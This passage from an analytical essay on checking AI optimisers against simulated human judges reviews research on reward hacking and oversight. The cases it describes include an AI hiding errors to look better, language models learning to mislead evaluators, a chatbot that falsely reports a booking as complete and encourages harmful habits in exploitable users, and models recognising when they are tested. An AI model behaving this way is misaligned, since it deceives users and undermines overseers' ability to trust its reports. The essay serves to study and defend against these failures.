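The bonds are harder to deal with, because nothing prompts her to object. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what happens when a system learns from a judge who sees only part of what it does. The judge sees an observation o and forms a belief B about which course of events s′ lies behind it. Her verdict then reflects an average over those possibilities:

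apparent value = Σ B(s′ given o) × G(s′)

G is the true value. A value model fitted to the judge's verdicts learns the apparent value, and an optimiser then searches for whatever looks best to her.

In an example from Lang and colleagues, an AI assistant installs software and can suppress the error messages. Suppose the installation works half the time. A success is worth 6 points, a failure with visible errors −5, and a failure with hidden errors −6, because it is harder to repair. Attempts then average 0.5 points if the assistant leaves errors visible and 0 if it hides them. But when the judge sees an empty log, she gives only a 20 per cent chance to a hidden failure and otherwise assumes that the assistant tried nothing, which is worth 0. She therefore values a hidden failure at −1.2, and hiding errors appears to her to average 2.4. Lang and colleagues use the term *deceptive inflation*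 for cases like this, where the system looks better because the judge overestimates it more.

The other failure comes from too little trust. Suppose a second installation also works half the time, and a success is worth 6 and a failure −1. By default the log records only errors, so it is empty whether the installation succeeds or the assistant skips it. The assistant can log everything instead, but the person dislikes long logs, so a success is then worth only 4.

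| What the assistant does | True value | Apparent value if she gives an empty log a 10% chance of meaning success | Apparent value if she gives it 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs, logs only errors | 2.5 | −0.2 | 2.2 |
| Installs, logs everything | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Skips the job | 0 | 0.6 | 5.4 |

A wary person ends up with long logs she doesn't want. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, meaning that the system gives up real value to stop the judge from underestimating it. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting on last week's work, so that the adviser is well informed but there is no time to plan the next step. A trusting person ends up with an assistant that does nothing. The best behaviour doesn't look best at any level of trust, because skipping the job always leaves the log empty.

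They also prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever the policy that looks best differs from the best policy. The average apparent value of a policy equals its true value plus the judge's average overestimate minus her average underestimate. Switching from the best policy to the one that looks best raises the apparent value and lowers the true value, so the overestimate must grow or the underestimate must shrink. The theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the judge sees, and that the system learns from unlimited comparisons.

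In the publisher's case, the bonds are an example of inflation, because the summary lists the headlines but omits the builder's accounts. Overjustification might look like reporters using half of a month's articles to explain how they checked the other half. A simulated reader working from the same summary would approve both.

### Correcting for what the judge believes

An engineer who knew the judge's beliefs could undo some of this damage. The wary person rates an empty log at 0.6. She thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it means success, and skipping the job is worth nothing to her. An engineer who knows both of these things can divide 0.6 by 0.1 to recover the true value of 6. Lang and colleagues tried this kind of correction in four small simulated cases. It produced the best policy in three, one of them by luck, while ordinary training produced it in none.

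The correction fails when her verdicts don't contain the information it needs. In the first installation, a success looks the same to her whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so her ratings determine only an average of the two cases. A value model could rate success with suppressed errors at 100 and still fit all her ratings, provided it rated ordinary success low enough to compensate. The same problem arose with discussions and quarrels in the publisher's comment section. Lang and colleagues show that some value models that fit the corrected feedback lead to worse policies than no correction.

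Nobody has beliefs about every possible sequence of events on a computer, let alone in a town. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose a simpler model, in which a person thinks in terms of features, such as whether a month of news is accurate. The true value of a month adds up how much of each feature it contains, multiplied by how much she values that feature. Her score does the same with the amounts she believes it contains. To infer her values from her scores, the engineer must know

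- which features she cares about;
- how much of each feature any plan really contains;
- how much of each she believes it contains, given what she sees;
- any limits on what she could value, if these are to narrow the answer.

Suppose she cares about local coverage and accuracy. She gives 8 points to a month that she believes has both, and 3 to one that she believes is local but inaccurate. Accuracy is therefore worth 5 points to her and local coverage 3. If she also gave 8 points to a third month because she missed its fabricated stories, the engineer can correct that score to 3. But if she had believed every month was accurate, the engineer could infer only that the two features add up to 8, not how much each is worth. Lang and Forré prove that this uncertainty disappears if the combinations of features she believes she has seen are varied enough to cover those that can really occur.

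The second item on the list is the hardest to supply. Somebody has to know that the third month's stories are fabricated to correct its score, and a publisher who knew that could have told her. The method is more useful when the facts come out later, because the publisher can then correct old ratings and refit the value model before the next plan.

Lang and Forré accept that nobody has an explicit list of what a person cares about. They show that an approximate belief model can be enough if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows. They suggest building one from the internal representations of large language models, but this suggestion is preliminary, and the paper is entirely theoretical.

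### What happened with real evaluators

The best-known evidence that training can make a judge less reliable comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained language models, now several generations old, on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words) and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program. For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models, one fitted to general preferences between chatbot answers and one fitted to people's judgements of such arguments. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study showed that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

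They then paid 35 experienced readers and ten programming students to check the outputs, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, but the share of correct outputs hardly changed.

| | Evaluators' errors, before and after training | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
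| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

A flawless simulation of the readers in the first row would approve 70 per cent of the wrong answers. The evaluators worked at least as hard as before, since they used all three minutes in the reading task and spent slightly longer on the programs. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow and could pass all of an evaluator's own tests even when it was wrong.

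Chandna, Fluri and Carroll cast doubt on whether ordinary training has this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they examined the original study's code and found that the reward models in the reading task never received the passage. The model being trained received very little of it. They estimate that 88.6 per cent of the training examples lacked the information needed to answer the question, so the model could learn to sound right but had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

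Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward. With the original set-up, they too saw the reward rise while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model that could fit it, and asked for the reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

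Chandna and colleagues covered one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. The evaluators in the original study did have the passage, so that study remains good evidence that people given a few minutes will approve many wrong answers from a system trained in this way. Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that the missing information was part of the design, because real evaluators also have limited information. On that reading, the experiment illustrates the problem Lang and colleagues describe, in which a reward that cannot depend on the facts favours whatever looks right. The replication suggests that a practical remedy is to let the judge see the relevant material, which for the bonds means the builder's accounts.

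### A harmful plan that everyone approves

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot over several rounds on ratings from its users instead of paid evaluators. Language models played the users and gave a thumbs up or down. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. The simulated users disliked hearing about errors, and the chatbot learned to report that the booking had gone through.

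In another setting, which resembled therapy, some simulated users wanted encouragement for harmful habits, such as drug use, and rewarded the chatbot for giving it. Even when only 2 per cent of users were like this, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage their habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

This is a problem for any test that asks people about their own treatment. A perfect simulation of every user would show almost unanimous approval, because the 98 per cent get good advice and the 2 per cent get the encouragement they wanted. If the publisher personalises its feeds, it should therefore show each plan to simulated readers other than the one it is meant for.

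Williams and colleagues found that mixing standard safety data into the training data did little, even at 75 per cent of the total, although it improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. With the booking tool, this filtering stopped the false reports, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking at all. The judging model could recognise blatant harm in the therapy setting but often missed subtler steering. Tests for flattery and toxic language mostly did not detect the change.

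All the users in this experiment were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them easy to exploit. The results show what training can find if such users exist, but not how many there are. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour. Chandna and colleagues, who include one of the experiment's two lead researchers, say that production systems optimised for user feedback have misled people too. Williams and colleagues argue that ratings from paid evaluators are harder to exploit, because the system usually has no information about the particular evaluator who will rate it.

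### Showing the judge what happens next

All these judges gave their verdict before they knew what the system's output would lead to. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, instead show the judge simulated consequences first, a method they call *hindsight simulation*. A customer asks a shopping chatbot about three products and decides which, if any, to buy. A *world model*, software that predicts what follows from an action, then simulates the outcome, such as a television that lacks the resolution the customer needed. The judge rates the chatbot only after seeing this outcome, and the ratings are used to train it.

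During training, language models played both the customer and the judge. Liang and colleagues then tested two chatbots on 200 people. One chatbot had been trained on ratings given straight after the conversation, and the other on ratings given in hindsight. Each participant received a shopping requirement, questioned one of the chatbots and decided whether to buy. After rating the chatbot from 1 to 5, buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone then rated the chatbot again, and buyers could return the product.

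| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of returns | 64% | 23% |

The true value is −1 for a product that fails the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid.

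People rated the two chatbots almost the same before they learned the outcome, and clearly differently afterwards. An operator who predicted the earlier ratings perfectly still could not have used them to tell which chatbot was serving its customers. This result, from different researchers using a different task, also supports the main worry behind Wen and colleagues' experiment, because training on immediate approval produced a chatbot that people liked but that left them worse off.

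The study covered ten shopping scenarios with answers generated in advance, and participants judged purchases against requirements someone else had given them. More importantly, they learned the real outcome. A shop can look up a television's resolution, but a publisher can offer only a forecast for a month of news that hasn't been published yet.

### Who supplies the forecast?

Liang and colleagues suggest that the AI's own world model can do it. If the world model never receives the conversation, nothing the chatbot says can influence the outcome that the judge sees. The world model may still be wrong, but the chatbot gains nothing by trying to make it wrong. To test this, they trained a small chatbot with a large world model and again with its own model in that role:

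| Source of the outcome | Rating, from −1 to 1 | True value |
|---|---|---|
| None, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Large model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Using its own model did little harm here. The argument covers what a chatbot learns to say, but an optimiser that searches through plans also needs a world model to predict what each plan would do, and the top-ranked plan may have won because the world model is wrong about it. Suppose the optimiser chose the bonds because its world model wrongly predicts that the builder will prosper. If the publisher uses the same model to show the subscriber a simulated December, she will see her neighbours collecting their interest and approve the plan with more confidence than before.

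How much the judge's approval helps depends on where her forecasts come from. Suppose ten of 1,000 plans are excellent and the world model recognises all ten, but also mistakes 1 per cent of the other 990 for excellent ones, which adds about ten duds. An optimiser that picks from these twenty has an even chance of picking a dud. If the judge sees consequences forecast by the same model, she approves all twenty and the chance stays the same. A second model that is just as accurate but makes unrelated mistakes would let through about one in a hundred of those duds, so nearly every approved plan would be excellent. If the second model shared half of the first model's mistakes, about five duds would pass along with the ten excellent plans, so a third of the approved plans would be duds.

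The forecast also has to reach far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues prove that a judge who sees N steps of correct consequences can misjudge the difference between two plans by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. At 0.99 a day, a forecast of thirty days still leaves room for an error of 73 per cent of the largest possible difference. With 300 days the figure falls to about 5 per cent, but few people would trust a forecast of a town's news that long. Such a forecast would also have to predict what readers do with the articles, so it inherits the weaknesses of simulated people. And the publisher would still have to choose which reader judges the simulated December, because by then the articles may have changed what she wants.

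### Asking the model what it knows

The optimiser's software might contain information that the builder is insolvent, perhaps because it processed the accounts while choosing the articles. The publisher would then like to ask it directly. Lang and colleagues connect this with the problem of getting a model to reveal information it has and people lack, which they describe as unsolved. Christiano and others named this problem *eliciting latent knowledge* in 2021.

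The obvious method, training the model to answer questions and having people mark the answers, can favour a model that predicts what people would believe over one that reports its own information. Suppose there are 1,000 questions about the effects of past plans, and people judge 980 correctly but are misled by appearances on the other 20. The model that reports its own information gets 980 marks, while the one that predicts people's beliefs gets 1,000. If the 20 misleading questions were removed, the two models would tie. They would give the same answers throughout training but differ on the bonds, where the publisher most needs the answer.

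Simulated endorsement makes it easy to confuse what a plan will do with what the judge expects it to do. If the publisher uses one language model both to forecast the consequences and to predict the judge's verdict, the forecast may describe what she would expect to happen. Her approval would then rest on her own mistaken beliefs, presented to her as a forecast.

Two results from the experiments above suggest that examining the model does not easily solve this problem. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In earlier work, a similar probe had detected planted flaws in programs almost perfectly, but on their trained model it did little better than guessing. The model may have contained no information that its programs were wrong. Williams and colleagues had their chatbot write out its reasoning before it answered. The reasoning almost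 always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had written.

For some consequences, the publisher can train the model on measured outcomes instead of people's opinions of its answers. It can have the model forecast, for example, hospital admissions after a water notice or a builder's missed payments, and then train it on what happened. It can also pay for a full investigation of a few randomly chosen plans, with an accountant for the bonds and a laboratory for the water, and compare the findings with the forecasts the simulated reader received. Lang and colleagues mention a similar mix of expensive full evaluations and cheap partial ones. But the measured outcomes have to arrive before the publisher needs the forecast, and a builder can pay interest for several years before it defaults.

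## How much should a pass raise confidence?

The publisher can't wait years to see whether the builder defaults, so it has to decide now how much a predicted yes should count. Call a value model sound if the plans it scores highest are good ones. Suppose the publisher starts with even odds that its model is sound, and that sound models pass the simulated reader's check 95 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, its confidence after a pass should be

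0.95 / (0.95 + share of unsound models that pass)

| Unsound models that pass | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 51% | 33% |
| 50% | 66% | 9% |
| 10% | 90% | 5% |

The publisher learns almost nothing from a check that nearly every model passes. How often sound models pass matters much less than how often unsound ones do. If 80 per cent of sound models passed instead of 95, a pass in the last row would still raise confidence to 89 per cent. The starting odds matter a great deal. A publisher who thought only one model in ten was sound would be just 51 per cent confident after a pass on the strictest check in the table.

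The publisher can estimate how often unsound models pass by deliberately making some. It could remove every complaint about crime coverage from its ratings, train fifty value models on the rest, let the optimiser pick a plan for each, and count the passes. The estimate will be too low if real flaws are harder to spot than planted ones, which may well be the case because whoever plants a flaw has already thought of it.

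Adding more simulated readers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose ten readers each pass 90 per cent of unsound models, and all ten approve the model being tested. If their verdicts are independent, the publisher's confidence that the model is sound should rise to 63 per cent. If all ten run on one language model with different profiles and pass the same unsound models, it stays at 51 per cent.

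### Errors that the judge shares

In the thousand-plan example, the winning plan scored 4.6 on average but was worth only 2.3. Now let a simulated reader score the winner, with errors as large as the value model's. If the errors are independent, the reader's score averages 2.3. If they correlate at 0.9, the reader repeats nine-tenths of the value model's error:

2.3 + 0.9 × 2.3 = 4.4

With a pass mark of 3, the correlated reader passes more than 99 per cent of typical winners, and the plans it passes are still worth 2.3 on average. The independent reader passes 28 per cent, and those are worth 2.8 on average.

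A test on ordinary plans would not show the publisher which kind of reader it had, because both readers' scores have the same correlation with true values, 0.71, across all 1,000 plans. The publisher would have to measure the shared error directly. It could ask subscribers to score a few hundred plans, subtract their scores from the value model's and from the simulated reader's, and see how closely the two sets of differences match. Each plan would need scores from several subscribers, because noise in a single score would enter both differences and make the errors look more alike than they are. The sample should also include some high-scoring plans, such as the all-crime month that both models may overrate.

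### Searching for a pass

Even when the reader is independent, a pass is weaker evidence if the optimiser can try again. Suppose a strict reader passes only 10 per cent of plans from unsound models, and its mistakes are independent from one plan to the next. If the optimiser can submit up to twenty plans and the publisher runs the first that passes, at least one plan from an unsound model will pass 88 per cent of the time. With a sound model, one almost always will. A pass then raises confidence that the model is sound from 50 per cent to only 53 per cent.

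A plan that survives this search probably succeeded partly because both the value model and the reader made errors, as with the plan chosen for the highest average of two scores. Training the optimiser on the reader's verdicts has the same effect, but involves many more attempts.

A publisher that knows the number of attempts can allow for them. To keep the chance of at least one false pass in twenty attempts at 10 per cent, the simulated reader could pass no more than about one bad plan in 200. But the publisher may not know the number, because an optimiser that can predict the reader's verdicts can discard every plan that would fail before submitting one. The publisher's records will then show one submission and one pass. It is therefore worth keeping a judge whose verdicts the optimiser never receives and cannot easily predict, and replacing that judge after it has rejected a few plans.

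### Failures too rare to appear in the test

A publisher can also test the whole process, by drawing plans at random, running the simulated reader on them and investigating fully the ones it passes. Count a plan as a failure if it passes and turns out to be bad. If a share p of plans fail, the chance that n independent tests find no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the largest p that the publisher cannot reject with 95 per cent confidence:

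(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, 2.996, rounded up. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the publisher can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one plan in 1,000 fails. A single failure would raise the limit to about 1.6 in 1,000.

This limit applies to plans like those in the test, and the optimiser favours others. Let M be the largest density ratio, so that no plan is more than M times as likely under the deployed optimiser as in the test. Every failing plan can then become at most M times as common, and so can all of them together:

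failure rate after deployment ≤ M × 3/n

With n = 3,000, the limit is 10 per cent for M = 100. For M = 1,000 it is 100 per cent, which is no guarantee. To get below 1 per cent with M = 1,000, the publisher would need 300,000 tests without a failure, or about 150 years of full-time work at an hour per test.

The easiest way round this is to test plans that the optimiser proposes. M is then 1, so 300 clean tests are enough for a limit of 1 per cent. But whenever the publisher refits the value model or lets the optimiser search harder, it must either run new tests or rely on the old ones with a larger M.

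None of this works if readers' verdicts change over time. If a month of crime stories led readers to reject a fifth of the plans they had accepted in September, that fifth would fail in October even with M = 1, and no number of tests run in September would reveal the problem.

### Optimisers with a known limit

For an optimiser that searches freely, M has no useful ceiling. It may always choose a plan that had a one in a trillion chance of appearing in the test, which makes M a trillion. Some methods of choosing do have a ceiling. The simplest is best-of-N, provided that the software draws its N plans from the test distribution. If a plan has probability p on each draw, the software can choose it only if it turns up at least once, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) uses this to limit its probability:

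1 − (1 − p)ᴺ ≤ N × p

So M is at most N. A publisher with 3,000 clean tests can use best-of-100 and expect at most 10 per cent of plans to fail. For best-of-1,000, the left-hand side gives a slightly better answer than the general rule. If one plan in 1,000 fails, the chance that at least one of the 1,000 draws fails is 63 per cent, still far too high to rely on.

A *quantiliser*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in a 2016 paper while a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets the ceiling differently. It ranks plans from a base distribution by score and picks at random from the top share q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) suggests weighting the base distribution by how likely a person is to choose each action. If q is one tenth, each plan in the top share becomes ten times as likely as before. In general, the increase is a factor of 1/q, so M is at most 1/q.

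The same reasoning limits harm that the value model misses. If ordinary plans cause hidden harm of k points on average, a quantiliser's plans cause at most k/q. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the resulting guarantee, which is the average score minus k/q. Suppose scores are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and that k is 0.02:

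| Share q | Average score | Most hidden harm | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (an ordinary plan) | 0 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.2 | 1.55 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 20 | −16.6 |

Choosing from the top tenth is the best of these. Choosing from the top thousandth adds less than two points to the score and risks a hundred times the hidden harm.

Taylor proved that no other strategy offers a better guarantee of this kind, but the guarantee holds only if the value model's hidden errors are mostly in one direction. If ordinary plans also have large hidden benefits, an average harm of 0.02 could be 5 points of harm offset by 4.98 points of benefit. A quantiliser might then pick mainly the harmful plans. Carey shows that without a ceiling on hidden benefits, the guarantee disappears.

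In Carey's experiments, software learned three games from human demonstrations and was given a flawed score to maximise in each. A simulated hopping robot, for example, got points for leaning forward, and the full optimiser leaned until it fell over. The quantilisers beat the full optimiser in all three games. Compared with plain imitation of the human players, one quantiliser did much better in the hopping task, but the quantilisers did somewhat worse in the other two, including a pinball game, the only task to which the guarantee applied.

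*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) combines the two methods. The software draws many plans and picks at random from the top 1/M, so with 10,000 plans and M = 100, it picks from the best 100. The density ratio stays at or below M however many plans the software draws, whereas under best-of-N it can grow with every extra draw. Sriraman and Block also bound how wrong the value model can be about the chosen plans. If the model misjudges one in 1,000 pairs of ordinary plans, it can overstate by at most 10 percentage points how often the winner of best-of-100 beats an ordinary plan.

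Researchers disagree about how good best-of-N is when N is well chosen. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, 2025) judges it by average true value, proves that it does badly when N is large, and proposes a more cautious method that does not get worse as N grows. Sriraman and Block judge it by how often its answer wins a comparison, and prove that with the right N it does nearly as well as any method can. They prefer comparisons because real people supply those rather than numerical values. For a safety check, though, the average seems the better measure, because a disastrous month and a slightly dull one can each count as a single loss in a comparison.

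As selection on an imperfect score becomes stronger, true value may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, according to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025).

Repeated choices weaken all these limits. If the publisher's software picks each day's articles by best-of-10, the ratio for a thirty-day month could reach 10^30. Even a daily ratio of 1.26 compounds to about 1,000 over thirty days. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games. The publisher should therefore draw and rank whole months, as in the original example, instead of choosing day by day.

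### A guarantee from correlation

The failure limit counts bad plans but takes no account of how bad they are. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, work with average true value. They start from a base policy, such as the way the publisher's old editors chose articles, and a value model whose scores have a correlation r with true values on what that policy does. *Reward hacking*, in their definition, is optimising such a model and ending up with less true value than the base policy gave. Measure scores and true values in standard deviations from the base policy's average. Then

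gain in true value ≥ (1/r) × (gain in score − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Here χ² is the average density ratio under the new policy, minus 1. It is zero if the policy has not changed and grows quickly when the optimiser favours plans that used to be rare.

A plan's score equals r times its true value plus √(1 − r²) times an error. Under the base policy, this error has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Changing the policy can raise the average error by at most √χ². Subtracting √(1 − r²) times that maximum from the gain in score, then dividing by r, gives the formula.

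The thousand-plan example, where r is 0.71, shows how much protection this offers. For best-of-N, χ² is N²/(2N − 1) − 1, or roughly N/2 when N is large.

| Plans searched | Gain in score | Guaranteed gain in true value | Actual gain with normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.11 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.51 | −3.5 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | −17.8 | 2.29 |

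The guaranteed gain is largest for best-of-4 and disappears by best-of-13. With a correlation of 0.95, it would last until between best-of-100 and best-of-200. The guaranteed gain is much smaller than the actual gain because the formula has to hold for every pattern of errors with the same correlation, including heavy-tailed ones.

The publisher also has to know r, and a sample may give the wrong figure. Suppose one month in a million is a disaster worth −1,000, and the value model gives it an ordinary score. Including these disasters lowers the true correlation from 0.71 to 0.5. A sample of 3,000 months would contain none of them 99.7 per cent of the time, and the publisher would go on using 0.71.

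For systems that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues calculate χ² from the situations the system reaches as well as its actions. They prove that almost no limit on changes in the actions alone can guarantee an improvement. One of their tests, in a simulator of diabetes patients, shows why. The value model put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A system could give slightly less insulin at each step, staying close to the base policy's actions, while patients' glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

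| Glucose simulator | True reward, in thousands |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Optimised without a penalty | −599.0 |
| Penalty on changes in actions | −74.8 |
| Penalty on changes in situations and actions | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 |

Optimising without a penalty did worse than the base policy in all five environments tested. Penalising changes in situations worked better than penalising changes in actions in the four environments where the two penalties differ. The fifth was language-model training, where each answer is a single choice, so the two penalties are the same. These comparisons use the penalty strength that did best on the true reward, which a publisher could not check.

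### A driving test for values

A tester can question an optimiser about its values instead of limiting how far it can stray. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) compare this to a driving test that a person could give to any system. The system should pass if its policy scores within ε of the best policy under the tester's own reward function.

The simplest version assumes that tester and system both value situations by adding up the same features, each multiplied by a weight. A feed might have features such as accuracy, local coverage and crime. Wherever the tester knows that action a is best and action b is worse, the system's weights w′ have to satisfy

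w′ · (features expected after a − features expected after b) > 0

A system that satisfies every such inequality will act as the tester wants. The tester can recover the weights by asking for them directly, or by asking how the system values enough different situations. The tester can also check the inequalities without recovering the weights, by asking which of two courses of action the system prefers. Many inequalities are redundant, so the test can be very short. In one grid world, reaching the goal earned 50 points, crossing an ordinary square lost 1 and crossing a water square lost 50. Two questions were enough. One checked that the system preferred reaching the goal to crossing more ordinary squares, and the other that it preferred crossing ordinary squares to crossing water.

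The features to expect after an action depend on the environment, so this test covers only the environment the tester had in mind. If the optimiser makes quarrels more common under local stories, the inequalities change too. Brown and colleagues also prove a more general result for a tester who can build environments. If rewards are scaled so that the worst situation is worth 0 and the best 1, the tester might value some situation at 0.6. In the first test environment, the system should stay in that situation for ever rather than accept a gamble with a 55 per cent chance of the best situation for ever and a 45 per cent chance of the worst. In the second, the chance of the best situation is 65 per cent, and the system should gamble. A system that chooses correctly both times must value the situation between 0.55 and 0.65.

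If it does so for every situation, its loss in any environment with the same situations and rewards is at most

2 × 0.05 / (1 − γ)

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, that is 1 point out of a possible 10. The guarantee still holds when the available actions and their results change. It would therefore cover the angry comment section if the discussion and the quarrel each counted as a situation with its own reward. It does not cover new situations, or a tester whose values change.

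Brown and colleagues describe this as a test with two questions, but answering each one requires the system's choice in every situation, so 1,000 situations require nearly 2,000 choices. The tester also has to know the exact value of each situation, which is what the publisher was trying to infer.

Both versions assume that the system is rational, meaning it always acts to maximise some fixed reward. A proof shows that, without this assumption, no finite number of observed actions can verify a system exactly. For example, a system that chose at random between a right and a wrong action would pass a ten-question test about once in 1,000 attempts.

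Brown and colleagues also tried a version for people who cannot write down their reward function. Software first infers the function from their preferences, then generates the test. In a driving simulator, where another program supplied the preferences, the best tests classified every system correctly, and one of them needed only six questions. In a small pilot, a test generated from real people's preferences was 72 per cent accurate. If that test is equally accurate for sound and unsound systems, a pass raises a publisher's confidence that a system is sound from 50 to 72 per cent.

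### Does the system act the same outside the test?

A test of values also relies on the system acting afterwards on the values it showed. A system that can recognise a test might behave well only then. Suppose a check catches 90 per cent of unsound systems that do not recognise it, but that unsound systems recognise it 80 per cent of the time and always pass when they do. The share that pass is then

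0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82

A pass raises confidence from 50 per cent to 54, instead of the 90 that the check would otherwise give.

Test recognition has already affected the testing of leading models. Anthropic's 2026 system card for its language model Claude Opus 4.6 describes preliminary tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo therefore expected to learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, and made no formal assessment. The remarks do not show that noticing the test changed the model's behaviour. A model that makes no such remarks may also have recognised the test, so their absence should not reassure the publisher.

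Simulated endorsement has an advantage here over most tests of chatbots. If the publisher fixes a list of 600 articles, shows it to the judge and then prints exactly those articles, the optimiser has no later chance to act differently. The advantage disappears when a plan leaves decisions open, for example when it includes covering whatever news breaks or replying to readers' comments. The judge then approves a description of future behaviour, and the publisher must check separately whether that description is accurate.

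A fixed plan can still have been found by searching for whatever the judge rewards. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that AI agents which had gone far outside their assigned test seemed mainly motivated by understanding how it was scored. An optimiser that learned the simulated reader's instructions could write its summaries to suit them. The publisher should keep those instructions out of the optimiser's reach, and choose which plans to investigate only after the optimiser has committed itself. Christiano's coin works on this principle, because nobody can behave differently in the cases under review before chance has selected them.

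The failure limit needs similar care, because an optimiser could propose ordinary months while the publisher is watching and alarming ones later, and the density ratio in the test records would still look harmless. The publisher can rely on a ceiling for M only if its own software enforces it, for instance by drawing the hundred plans itself and using the value model only to score them.

### How much of the checking can software do?

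Full investigations are expensive, so a publisher will want software to do as many of them as possible. The main argument against this is that checking plans against a standard is a different job from setting the standard. Software can count crime stories or look up whether a builder has filed its accounts. But somebody also has to decide whether a month that leaves readers better informed but more frightened counts as a failure, and there is no independent answer to compare that decision with. If an AI system makes the decision, the publisher needs some way to check its judgement, and if another AI system does the checking, its judgement needs checking too.

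Defenders of automation can reply that nobody verifies people this thoroughly either. Scientists rely every day on results they have not repeated, because others can examine, challenge and correct the work. On this view, an automated judge needs to handle unusual cases stably and predictably, and people need to be able to find and correct its errors, but it doesn't have to be provably right.

That standard is reasonable, but the publisher needs evidence that a judge meets it. The publisher can find a judge's errors only by comparing some of its verdicts with something more reliable, and a judge that recognises when people are checking could look stable for years. The case for automating part of the work is therefore much stronger than the case for automating all of it.

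Partial automation can be worthwhile even with a mediocre judge. Suppose an optimiser proposes 1,000 plans, 100 of them bad. A simulated reader blocks 80 of the bad plans and mistakenly blocks 90 of the 900 good ones. Of the 830 plans that pass, 20 are bad, so the share of bad plans falls from 10 per cent to 2.4 per cent. The publisher gets this benefit even without believing that the value model is sound.

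The publisher needs people to find out that 2.4 per cent of the plans that passed are failures. If it fully investigated 300 of those plans, chosen at random, it would expect to find about seven failures. Meanwhile, software could search for odd plans, estimate density ratios and sort the rejected plans by likely cause. Rectification would let the publisher combine the human verdicts with the simulated ones to estimate approval more precisely.

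The investigations would also show what kinds of plan pass the test. If most of the failures were dull months, the publisher could probably accept them. If they included recommendations to buy an insolvent builder's bonds, the publisher would need a person to check every plan that gave financial advice, whatever the simulated reader predicted.
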